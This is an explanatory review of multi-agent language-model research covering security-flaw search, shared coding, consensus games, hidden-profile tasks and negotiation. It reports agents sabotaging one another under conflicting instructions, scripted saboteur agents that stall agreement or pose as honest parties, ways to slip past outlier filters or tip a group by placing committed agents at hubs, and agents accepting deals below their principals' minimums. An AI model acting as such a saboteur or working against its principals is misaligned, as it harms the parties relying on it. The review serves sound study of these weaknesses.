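Searching for security flaws suits a group of agents because they can look in different places and one agent's mistake does not spoil another's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search of 15 open-source software projects by 45 agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all received the same instructions and could write to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which flaws were real and new.

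The group, using the model Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million. Independent agents using the same model found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, or about 3 per million. But the independent agents had to search particular parts of each project's core code, while the group could look anywhere and found about half of its flaws outside the core. Counting only flaws in the core code, Anthropic judged that the two approaches used a comparable number of tokens per flaw.

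Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a measure for cases like this, which they call collaboration gain:

*Γ = group's performance ÷ best performance of one agent with the same total resources*

A value above 1 means that working together helped beyond the effect of the extra computing power. Anthropic's figures aren't enough to calculate this value. If the independent agents had kept finding flaws at the same rate for 27 million tokens, they would have found about 87, a third of the group's total. But agents confined to one part of the code would probably run out of easy-to-find flaws, and agents free to search everywhere might do much better. A fair comparison would give the independent agents the same number of tokens and the same freedom to search as the group, and remove only the forum and the peer review.

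Cooperation did seem to change how the group worked. Its agents built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so someone who wanted to find as many flaws as possible would do well to run both kinds of search. The choice of model also made a large difference. A group running the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

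### Building a game together

Programmers who write one product together depend on one another much more. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The agents shared a forum and a code repository. One version of the instructions told them to form teams, another named the teams to form, and a third made one agent the chief executive, who assigned work to the rest. The choice of instructions made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace too fast for human players.

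Anthropic also measured how the agents worked together. To change shared code, an agent opens a pull request, and the change takes effect once someone merges it. The merge rate is the share of these requests that are merged. Code sharing measures how much of the code in the files an agent works on other agents wrote.

| Model | Merge rate | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | low, especially in large groups | agents edited the same files, but their changes often clashed |
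| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | high | low, since agents mostly kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | high | relatively high |

In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, most of which came to nothing. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes by rarely touching one another's files. Anthropic regards this as a failure to collaborate, but working in separate files can be a sensible way to divide work if the parts fit together at the end. We can't tell from the measures which view is right, because a useless change still counts as a success in the merge rate, and Sonnet 5's better teamwork did not produce a good game.

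The results show that coordination doesn't simply improve with general ability, since Sonnet 5 was the only model that both shared and merged frequently. But they cover only agents with the same assignment. When Anthropic gave agents incompatible instructions for the same software, the agents sabotaged one another.

### Identical agents choosing different jobs

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch of the code called "mvp-game-loop". This is an example of the symmetry trap, in which identical agents make the same choice when they need to make different ones.

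Yuan and colleagues built a test in which two agents have ten steps to collect eight targets without sending messages. Some targets require exactly one agent and others require both at once. The agents use the same model and instructions, except that one is labeled "Leader" and the other "Follower".

The labels alone did not help, because neither label specifies a target. A common remedy is to have each agent predict what its teammate will do. But if each agent expects the other to take the red ball, both may switch to the blue one and collide there. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when the agents needed to meet at the same target, which they did well even without predicting, but only about 30% of the time when they needed to separate.

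Yuan and colleagues instead have each agent work out a plan for the whole team, in a method they call Theory of Scene:

1. Describe the current situation.
2. Decide whether the labels already divide the work or the agents' jobs overlap.
3. Decide whether each target needs the agents to come together, split up or take turns.
4. Derive a division of labour for everyone, and carry out the part that goes with one's own label.

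For example, both agents might list the balls from left to right and assign the first to the Leader and the second to the Follower. Because they reason alike, they tend to arrive at the same plan, and each takes the part assigned to its label. The average success rate was 99.6% with this method, compared with 71.1% for agents that predicted their teammates. Without the third step, success fell to 18.0% on tasks that mixed both kinds of target.

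The method also helped in two existing tests. In a simulation where five agents harvest a shared resource, the total harvest rose from 207 to 400 because the resource lasted longer. In a cooking game, output rose from 1.41 times to 1.67 times that of agents that neither predict one another nor use the method. The main experiments all used one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The designer also has to break the symmetry between the agents by giving them different labels from the start, and the agents then work out how to use those labels.

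### Settling conflicts without negotiation

Robots can avoid some collisions in a similar way, if each decides which robot should get a disputed goal rather than which goal to take itself. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) tested this with two to six simulated robots on a grid. Each robot has its own copy of the same language model, and the aim is for the last robot to reach its goal as early as possible. The robots exchange their rankings of the goals once. If two choose the same goal, each separately names the robot that should get it. If they disagree, they try once more, and if they still disagree, the program picks one of them at random.

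In one case, robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. G is closer for both. If robot 1 takes G, robot 2 needs 8 steps to reach H. If robot 2 takes G, both robots finish within 5 steps. Both copies of the model chose robot 2 to take G. A rule that favours the lower-numbered robot would have chosen robot 1.

Across 8,511 conflicts, robots using five of the seven models agreed at the first attempt more than 90% of the time. The rates were 96.6% and 99.0% for two versions of Gemma 4, but 70.7% and 60.6% for two Llama models. With every model, the robots finished sooner on average than under the lower-number rule. With Gemma 4, they needed about 13.8 steps, close to the best possible average of 13.2.

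The lower-number rule is a weak baseline because it ignores distance. Sinishaw and colleagues gave every robot a full map and all the distances, so each robot could have run the same short program to calculate the best assignment and break ties by number, and they would always have agreed. The experiment is more useful as evidence that identical models can often agree without such a program. If the robots belonged to rival firms, though, each would have a reason to name itself.

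### One learned rule for every agent

Labels and full maps become harder to provide as a group grows. In *Waggle*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to follow one rule that every agent applies to what it can see locally. The agents have no roles, no permanent names and no view of the whole group. In each round, an agent looks at its own evidence, its current commitment and short notes from its neighbours. It then acts, and can also send a note or change its commitment. Each note records how much support and conflict its claim has met, and expires after a while, like the fading scent trails of simulated ants.

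The model first trains by imitating another model's decisions. Training then adds two exercises, one that rewards the model for making the same decision when its neighbours' names and order change, and one in which it predicts how the notes around it will develop.

Zou and colleagues tested the rule on problems in which each agent holds part of the information and can contact only a few others:

| Method | 16 agents | 32 agents | 64 agents |
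|---|---|---|---|
| Waggle | 86.3% | 79.0% | 58.2% |
| Agents trained by ordinary imitation | 79.0% | 69.0% | 43.7% |
| Hand-written local rule | 77.6% | 69.7% | 15.0% |
| Plain messages | 74.7% | 67.0% | 14.3% |

Much of Waggle's advantage over the hand-written rule in the largest group seems to come from training of any kind, since ordinary imitation also did much better than the rule. Waggle's success still fell as the group grew, and with 64 agents it solved only 17.1% of the hardest problems. Without further training, a group of 128 succeeded about 83% as often as a group of 64.

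The rule also worked fairly well when information changed, which matters for decisions like sharing a power line in a heatwave. Zou and colleagues let a group settle on an answer and then introduced evidence against it. The agents dropped the old answer and built a correct new one in 88.5% of cases, compared with 80.0% without the two extra training exercises. Recovery rates fell sharply when the researchers stopped agents from responding to conflicting notes or from withdrawing their commitments.

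Fixed software, rather than anything the agents learned, checks that each new note matches its sender's own evidence, passes notes along and deletes them when they expire. In a real group with different owners, somebody would have to build and run that software, and it would need access to private evidence that the owners might not want to share. Zou and colleagues warn that without such checks, malicious messages could spread from neighbour to neighbour and influence what the whole group does.

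## Experiments: reaching agreement and sharing information

Agents with a shared goal often have to agree on one answer, such as an evacuation route or a figure for a power line's capacity. In the simplest experiments, the agents have no stake in which answer they choose, so any failure comes from how they reason and communicate.

### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a random whole number from 0 to 50 and told the group to agree on a single number. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a reason, read the other proposals, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if all the honest agents then held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

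With no saboteur present, groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen, and most failed groups ran out of time. The agents had all the information they needed to agree, but they had no common rule for using it. A very short program that made every agent adopt the lowest number proposed in the first round would always bring an honest group to immediate agreement.

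Berdoz and colleagues tested only two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The larger succeeded 67.4% of the time and the smaller 15.8%, so we can infer little about today's best models from the average of the two.

Groups of honest Qwen3-14B agents did worse when their instructions warned that malicious agents might be present. With the warning, they succeeded 59.1% of the time. Without it, they succeeded 75.4% of the time and needed about half as many rounds. The instructions without the warning also told the agents that everyone was honest, so that reassurance may explain some of the difference.

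Adding one to four real saboteurs to eight honest agents reduced success further. The saboteurs mostly stalled the group and rarely led it to a bad number. The classical limit of *N* ≥ 3*B* + 1 assumes that saboteurs can tell different agents different things, but these had to send everyone the same message.

### Filtering out extreme values

Anand and Pappas found that a filter borrowed from classical consensus algorithms restores agreement in a similar game. Before an agent reads the proposals, software removes the *B* lowest and the *B* highest, where *B* is the number of saboteurs the filter has to guard against.

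Suppose seven agents, two of them saboteurs, propose 1, 20, 22, 25, 26, 30 and 49. The filter removes two numbers from each end, and every agent sees 22, 25 and 26. If the saboteurs instead propose the two highest numbers, the filter removes those and the two lowest honest numbers. Whatever the saboteurs propose, the remaining numbers lie within the range of the honest ones.

The experiment used 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, another small model. In one set of ten runs with two saboteurs, the honest agents agreed once without the filter and every time with it. The filter also helped when there were no saboteurs, raising success from 60% to 100%, because it narrowed the spread of numbers the agents saw. Success was easier here than in Berdoz's game because the final number did not have to be one that an agent started with.

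These gains came from a complete network, in which every agent can message every other. Anand and Pappas also tried a dense network with some links missing. Groups with four or fewer saboteurs usually agreed there even without the filter, so it added little. In both networks, the saboteurs had instructions to push towards the extremes, which the filter removes, and they did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a saboteur could get past it by proposing numbers within the range of the honest agents' proposals.

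In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) have each agent score its neighbours' answers for correctness, because software can't sort written answers from low to high. The agent discards up to *F* of the worst answers, but only those that score lower than its own, and then revises its answer using the rest. An earlier method relied on senders' stated confidence, which a liar can inflate.

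Lee and colleagues compared the methods on commonsense questions in groups of seven agents, with four strong agents, two weak ones and a saboteur that always claimed full confidence. When all the agents could message one another, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% under the earlier method but stayed at 69.5% under the new one. The filter preserved the agents' existing accuracy but did not improve it. It needs a network with enough links that, after every agent has ignored *F* neighbours, at least one agent's messages can still reach everyone, directly or through others.

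Filters like these can do harm when the outlier is correct. If one sensor detects that a power line's capacity has dropped to two blocks while six others still show three, a filter that removes the highest and lowest readings discards the only correct one.

### Facts that only one agent holds

Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts that everyone has favour the wrong choice. Suppose four agents must choose a building where residents can shelter from the heat, and every fact counts for one point:

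| | Library | Sports hall |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that all four agents have | air conditioning, central location, lift | plenty of space |
| Facts that only one agent has | none | generator (agent 1), showers (agent 2), open all night (agent 3), nurse (agent 4) |
| Points as each agent sees it | 3 | 2 |
| Points when the agents pool their facts | 3 | 5 |

If the agents vote immediately, the library wins by four votes to none. If only agent 1 mentions its private fact, the other three agents count three points for each building. If a second agent also shared its private fact, no agent would still count more points for the library. The agents may never share that second fact, because their opening statements all favour the library and each can take the others' agreement as confirmation.

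Anthropic ran 400 such discussions per model, with four agents choosing between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time. Groups using the other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Four agents voting by coin toss would give the better option a majority 31% of the time (5 of 16 cases), so most of these discussions were of little or no use.

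*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) found a similar gap with 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Across 65 tasks, groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. The best groups, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. Human groups showed the same weakness on three of the tasks, choosing correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

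To find the cause, Li and colleagues changed how the agents discussed 18 of the tasks:

| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A secretary agent summarises every round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange facts and doubts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's facts revealed at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row shows that the agents can combine the facts once they have them, but in ordinary discussion they don't mention the decisive ones. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised accuracy on three tasks to only 46.7%.

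The exchange-then-decide method works better because it gives each agent specific tasks. For two rounds, every agent states one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the best evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. In the shelter example, an agent looking for a reason against the library is likely to mention what it knows in the sports hall's favour.

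Appointing a dissenter is less reliable. Having one of four agents argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Larger groups also seemed to gain less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points with three agents and less than one with seven. The evidence on group size is weak because groups of different sizes worked on different tasks, and most sizes had only five to seven tasks.

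### A scout that lies

Another of Anthropic's experiments tested whether an agent would trust unreliable reports too much. The agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what honest scouts reported. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

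Developers can't fix both problems just by adjusting how readily agents trust one another. Suppose an agent believes a report from a lone source with probability *q*. In a hidden-profile task, the lone source is right, so the agent is right with probability *q*. When the lone source is the lying scout, the agent is right with probability 1 − *q*. Raising *q* from 50% to 90% raises accuracy to 90% in the first case and lowers it to 10% in the second. If the two situations are equally common, average accuracy is 50% for any *q*.

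An agent can do better only by telling the situations apart. In these tests, it can use the fact that other scouts contradict the liar, while nobody contradicts the agent who knows about the nurse. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can evidently learn to make the distinction. This clue disappears if a liar makes only claims that nobody else can check. In such cases, people rely on reputations, courts and reviewers, and Anthropic points out that agents do not yet have equivalents.

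### Explanations and newer models

*Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) tested six recent models: three versions of GPT-5.6 and the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude 5.5. Four agents estimated how many workers a site would need in each of three roles. All had the same description of the work, and each had one private fact about the coming week. After ten rounds, the median of their estimates became the decision.

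When the agents saw one another's estimates and explanations, the groups reached an accurate answer and agreed on it, to within one worker per role, in 91.7% of 240 runs, compared with 3.3% when they saw only the numbers. Agents who see only the numbers can agree without learning one another's private facts. In a simplified case, a site normally needs 10 workers, four private facts each add 2, and each agent knows one of them. Every agent first estimates 12, so the agents agree and the middle value is also 12, but the correct answer is 18.

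These agents knew that each of them had a private fact, which makes the task easier than a hidden profile. In a harder version with six agents, two of the facts described the same contract in different units, and another cancelled a contract. With explanations, the middle estimate was accurate in 68.3% of runs, but only 38.3% of runs had both an accurate middle estimate and agreement among the agents. Claude Sonnet achieved both in all 40 of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5 of 40. Gao had not told the agents to agree, so their disagreement is not a failure to follow instructions.

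Explanations also helped when a group's membership changed. They kept an agent's information in the record after it left. When an agent left without notice, the remaining agents succeeded in 41 of 48 runs if they had seen its explanations and in 20 of 48 if they had seen only its numbers.

The form of the information matters too. In Wang, Yang and colleagues' *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026), two GPT-5.1 agents planned a menu together, and each knew different things about the ingredients and the guests' tastes. When the information was numerical, the pair earned 95.6% of the maximum score, about the same as a single agent that had all the information. When the guests' tastes were described incompletely in ordinary language, the pair earned 56.0% and the single agent 90.7%. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' internal reasoning, which may have lowered these scores.

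### Conventions without a leader

Some decisions need no facts at all, only a shared habit. A convention would have helped the two driving models that yielded to ambulances on opposite sides of the road. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how a convention can arise without anybody proposing it, using the naming game:

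1. The program picks two of 24 agents at random and shows both the same ten letters.
2. Each chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice.
3. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.
4. Each agent remembers its last five turns, and the program picks another pair.

No agent sees the whole group or has any information that one exists, yet the group settled on one letter with all four models tested. With three of the models, it did so within 15 rounds of play, counted across the whole group. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

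The groups favoured some letters even when individual agents did not. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents started with an almost even split. But an agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next 84.8% of the time. An agent that had failed with Q and then M chose Q next only 45.1% of the time. This asymmetry makes M slightly more common, so agents match on M more often and have more reason to repeat it. Testing individual agents with no history would not reveal the bias.

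Critics suggested that the models had recognised the game from their training data and were repeating a known result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) answers that the models, when asked about the game, described having a single partner. The strategy they gave for that case, repeating whatever works, would leave different pairs stuck on different letters. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) raises another objection, that a game which rewards agents for matching can be expected to produce a convention. The group's bias is therefore more informative than the agreement itself.

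That bias matters more in larger groups. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of size is non-linear and differs between models. As *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes these results, above a certain size every group that reaches agreement picks the same word. The choice then depends on the model and no longer on the group's history.

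### Overturning a convention

Agents that never change their choice, sometimes only a few of them, can convert everyone else. Flint Ashery and colleagues let a group settle on one letter and then added agents that always chose the other letter. The share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% of the group with Llama 3, or one agent in 48, to 67% with Llama 2. Overturning a letter that the model favoured took more agents. In experiments with people, the share needed was about 25%.

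The position of these agents matters as much as their number. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents that chose words with probabilities taken from four language models. In a network where a few agents had many links and most had few, the median tipping point was 16% when the committed agents were placed at random, 3% when they held the best-connected positions and 35% when they held the worst-connected ones. An attacker who places committed agents in this way needs no false messages or hacked agents. For most of the models, networks were also easier to tip than groups in which any agent could meet any other, so tests on such groups can make a convention look safer than it is.

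Agents also follow majorities when they can see everyone's opinion. According to *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), De Marzo, Castellano and García found that an agent choosing between two opinions picks A with probability

*P = ½ (tanh(βm) + 1)*

Here *m* is the group's lean, from −1 if everyone favours B to 1 if everyone favours A, and *β* is how strongly agents follow the majority. If all the agents follow this rule, a lean of *m* becomes tanh(*βm*) on average, which is close to *βm* when *m* is small. A split of 55 to 45 grows to about 93 to 7 with *β* = 1.5, but fades to an even split with *β* = 0.8. A group therefore forms a common opinion only if *β* is greater than 1.

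For Llama 3, *β* dropped to 1 at about 50 agents, so larger groups stayed divided. More capable models showed no such limit below about 1,000 agents. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that, for three newer models, the pull stayed the same or grew slightly as groups increased from 20 to 500 agents. Stronger conformity makes agreement easier, but the formula doesn't account for which opinion is right.

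### Voting or consensus

A discussion also needs a rule for ending it. Under a consensus rule, agents revise a shared answer until enough of them accept it, while a voting rule keeps rival answers open until a final ballot. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared three consensus rules and four voting rules in groups of three Llama 3 agents.

Consensus did better than voting on tests of knowledge, by an average of 2.8 percentage points. Voting did better on tests of reasoning, by an average of 13.2 points, but the gap varied widely between tests. On murder mysteries, voting groups scored 54.8%, while consensus groups scored 28.4%, about the same as a single agent. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, the two rules did almost equally well. Approval voting, which lets agents vote for as many answers as they like, produced no decision 59% of the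 time because agents tended to approve everything.

The best rule also depends on the model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *L-MAD*, tested groups on whether a given law supports a given conclusion:

| Model | Best single-agent method | Consensus | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.5% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
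| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |

Voting did better with the two smaller models and consensus with the two larger ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that weaker agents accept one another's mistakes too readily, while stronger ones catch them. Many of the differences are small for a test of 264 questions, and with the weakest and the strongest models, neither kind of group beat a single agent. Both this study and Kaesberg's found that more agents helped slightly and more rounds of discussion tended to hurt.

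Voting can improve accuracy without any discussion. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%. *Debate or Vote* (2025) argues that this effect accounts for most of the benefit of debates between agents. In its mathematical model, hearing from peers leaves an agent's belief in the right answer unchanged on average. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found this pattern with one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, but a lasting gain from debate with another, Qwen3-4B.

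The case for skipping discussion depends on every agent having all the relevant information. In the shelter example, the agents unanimously pick the library if they vote immediately, and adding more agents with the same shared facts would only add votes for it.

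## Experiments: agents negotiating for different stakeholders

When agents share a goal, a disagreement usually means one of them lacks a fact or has made a mistake. Agents that work for different parties can know all the same facts and still disagree, because a deal that suits one party may be bad for another. To study these conflicts of interest, researchers give each language-model agent private instructions about what its party wants and let the group bargain.

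### Scored negotiation games

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that later studies have built on. It adapts a role-play exercise for teaching negotiation, in which six parties discuss a project such as an airport. The parties must settle five issues, each with three to five options, giving 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret score for every option and a minimum total it will accept. One party proposes the project and makes the final offer, and another provides the money and has a veto. The final offer passes if it satisfies at least five of the six parties, including these two.

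A smaller, invented game shows how the scores work. An energy company proposes a battery for a local power line, the city helps pay for it and has a veto, and the residents live nearby. The three parties negotiate the battery's size and whether it goes in the park or in the bus depot's yard. As in the full game, a deal can go ahead without one party's agreement, but the proposer and the party with the veto must both accept it.

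| Deal | Company (minimum 55) | City (minimum 55) | Residents (minimum 60) | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, park | 100 | 50 | 10 | no |
| Large, yard | 80 | 30 | 80 | no |
| Medium, park | 80 | 80 | 20 | yes |
| Medium, yard | 60 | 60 | 90 | yes |
| Small, park | 50 | 100 | 30 | no |
| Small, yard | 30 | 80 | 100 | no |

The company first proposes its favourite deal, a large battery in the park, and the city refuses. The company then offers a medium battery in the park, which passes, although the residents get only 20 points. Moving the battery to the yard would satisfy everyone and raise the total from 180 to 210. It would also be the Nash bargaining solution, because it is the only deal that beats every party's fallback. But the company and the city would each lose 20 points, and the rule doesn't require them to offer it. The company also can't see the residents' scores, so it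 would have to work out from their messages that they care more about the site than the size.

In the full game, each agent spoke four times before the final offer. With the most successful instructions, GPT-4 agents ended with a passing deal in 81% of games but satisfied all six parties in only 33%, so more than half of the passing deals left one party below its minimum. The proposer offered a passing deal at some point in every game but later moved away from it in about a fifth of them. Success fell to 60% without the instruction to work out what the other agents wanted. GPT-3.5 agents succeeded at most 20% of the time, and about a fifth of their proposals did not even meet their own party's minimum.

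These results also depend on how strongly the instructions encourage compromise. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) includes a version that tells agents to treat a deal among all the parties as very important, as long as they get their own minimum. A real company might not value a deal that much, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested greedy agents, which tried to get as much as possible for themselves, and saboteurs, which tried to isolate one party by promoting deals that only that party would oppose. They found that the compromising agents could reward a greedy agent's demands. GPT-4 agents also got better results than GPT-3.5 agents in the same role, so a party with a weaker agent may get a worse deal.

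### A saboteur among familiar partners

Stakeholders often meet again, so their agents can learn who bargains in good faith. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested this with a set-up called TASMAN, in which five agents played 20 different negotiation games in a row. One agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail while posing as an ordinary party. The agents took turns proposing a complete deal, and the others voted on it. A deal needed four of the five votes, counting the proposer's own, and a game ended without a deal if none had passed after 15 rounds. The four honest agents could pass a deal without the saboteur, and every game had at least seven deals that met the minimums of all four.

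After each game, every agent updated a private trust score for each of the others. The scores ran from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5, and they were the only information about past games that agents had when they negotiated. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of calculating them:

- In the beta reputation system, the agent counts each party's good and bad acts, such as keeping or breaking a commitment, and a program turns the counts into a score.
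- With a rubric, the agent rates five kinds of behaviour, such as how often a party's vote helped to sink a deal by the narrowest margin. It chooses how much weight to give each.
- In free-form assessment, the agent chooses its own criteria.

The beta reputation system adds one unit of evidence per game, divided between good evidence *g* and bad evidence *b* in proportion to the counts. Evidence from earlier games shrinks by 10% each time. The score is

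*trust = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2)*

Suppose a party does three good things and one bad thing in the first game. Then *g* = 0.75 and *b* = 0.25, and its score rises from 0.5 to 1.75/3 = 0.58. If it does only bad things in the second game, *g* shrinks to 0.675 and *b* becomes 0.225 + 1 = 1.225, so its score falls to 1.675/3.9 = 0.43. The other two methods take 70% of the old score and add 30% of the agent's rating for the latest game.

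The agents soon identified the saboteur, giving it the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game, whichever method they used. The best method depended on the model. Over all 20 games, free-form assessment identified the saboteur about 98% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash but 75% to 89% of the time with Grok 4.1 Fast. The rubric worked better with Grok than with Gemini. The beta reputation system identified the saboteur more than 89% of the time with both models.

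Identifying the saboteur did not reliably lead to more deals. The next table shows how often games ended in agreement when agents used free-form assessment. One or two of the honest agents were hard bargainers, told to hold out for more than their minimum.

| | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47.0% | 36.5% | 41.5% | 45.5% |
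| Trust scores without advice | 47.0% | 48.5% | 46.5% | 45.0% |
| Trust scores with advice on using them | 47.0% | 52.5% | 53.5% | 68.5% |
| Advice, but every score fixed at 0.5 | 41.5% | 31.0% | 36.5% | 49.0% |

Trust scores without advice did not significantly increase agreement for either model, whichever method the agents used. Advice on how to use the scores when proposing and voting helped Grok in both settings and Gemini in one. The advice helped little when the scores contained no information. In another test, Sarker and colleagues kept the scores that Grok agents had formed without advice and added only the advice. Agreement in games with one hard bargainer rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on the method, which shows that the agents already had useful information but had not acted on it.

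The agents' private reasoning helps to explain why. If the saboteur votes against a deal, it passes only if all three other voters accept it. Some agents rejected a deal because they expected the saboteur's vote to make it fail, and their own rejection then caused the failure. Others turned down acceptable offers because they hoped for better ones later. In about 90% of the failed Gemini games with trust scores and two hard bargainers, the group had voted on a deal that met every honest party's minimum, and a single hard bargainer had joined the saboteur in rejecting it. Only 0.8% of the time did agents in this position realise that their vote was decisive. Gemini agents also ignored or set aside their trust scores in most of these votes, while Grok agents seldom did, which may be why advice helped Grok more.

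More agreement is not always better for the principals. Without trust scores, GPT-5.4 Mini agents with reasoning switched off reached a deal in 99.5% of games, but in about two-thirds of those deals at least one agent accepted less than its party's minimum. Grok agents reached more deals when given advice, and the additional deals did benefit the parties. With free-form assessment, the honest parties' average gain above their minimums rose by 28% when there were two hard bargainers and by 45% when there was one.

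Each game had only one saboteur. Two saboteurs could have blocked every deal under the same voting rule, no matter how well the honest agents used their trust scores.

### Two programs that control the same batteries

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) examines a more technical conflict. The study was done at PNNL, which also ran the Olympic Peninsula trial. On a simulated power network, two programs issue orders to the same two diesel generators and two batteries. The cost program tries to minimise costs, while the resilience program saves fuel and stored energy for emergencies. In the single hour tested, the 19th of the day, the cost program ordered the generators to produce 600 kilowatts and the batteries to discharge at 337.5 kilowatts. The resilience program ordered the generators off and the batteries to charge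 at the same rate.

Each program had an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent used its program to calculate the ideal settings and to find concessions that did the least damage to its goal, without telling the other agent what that goal was. The researchers compared three ways of reaching a decision:

1. **Bilateral negotiation.** The two agents send each other offers and counter-offers.
2. **Mediation.** A third agent collects their proposals and suggests compromises, giving more weight to an agent that makes concessions.
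3. **Fixed procedure.** A formula calculates the compromises instead. If the agents haven't agreed after ten rounds, the last compromise takes effect.

The formula starts with the plain average of the two proposals. In each later round, it measures how far an agent's proposals are from the latest compromise *c*:

*w = (distance from the agent's first proposal to c) / (distance from its current proposal to c)*

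The new compromise is the average of the current proposals, weighted by *w*. Take the generators alone. The agents start at 600 and 0 kilowatts, so the first compromise is 300. The cost agent then drops to 400 and the resilience agent rises only to 50. Their weights are 300/100 = 3 and 300/250 = 1.2, and the new compromise is

*(3 × 400 + 1.2 × 50) / (3 + 1.2) = 300*

A plain average would have been 225, so the cost agent would have lost ground by making the larger concession. The weights prevent this.

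With several devices, the agents can also make trades. The resilience program's formula penalizes a kilowatt from a generator and a kilowatt from a battery equally, but the cost program benefits more from using the batteries. Replacing diesel power with battery power helps the cost program without hurting the resilience program. Most negotiations ended with little diesel power and a modest discharge from the batteries. In one bilateral trial, the agents took five rounds to agree on no diesel and 235 kilowatts from the batteries. One mediated trial took nine rounds. In one trial of the fixed procedure, the agents never agreed, because the resilience agent almost stopped making concessions and refused to let the batteries discharge.

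Poudel and colleagues ran 20 trials of each method and scored the results from 0, the worst outcome for a program, to 1, its ideal:

| Method | Cost program | Resilience program |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bilateral negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Every method beat the simple average, although mediation hardly helped the cost program. Bilateral negotiation reached deals that nobody could improve for one program without harming the other. Poudel and colleagues found that bilateral negotiation's results varied widely between trials and often favoured one side, while the more structured methods were more consistent and fairer but missed some of the possible gains. The averages in the table don't show this difference in fairness, because the gap between the two programs is smaller for bilateral negotiation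 (0.07) than for mediation (0.12). The unfairness of bilateral negotiation must therefore lie in individual trials, which partly cancel out in the average.

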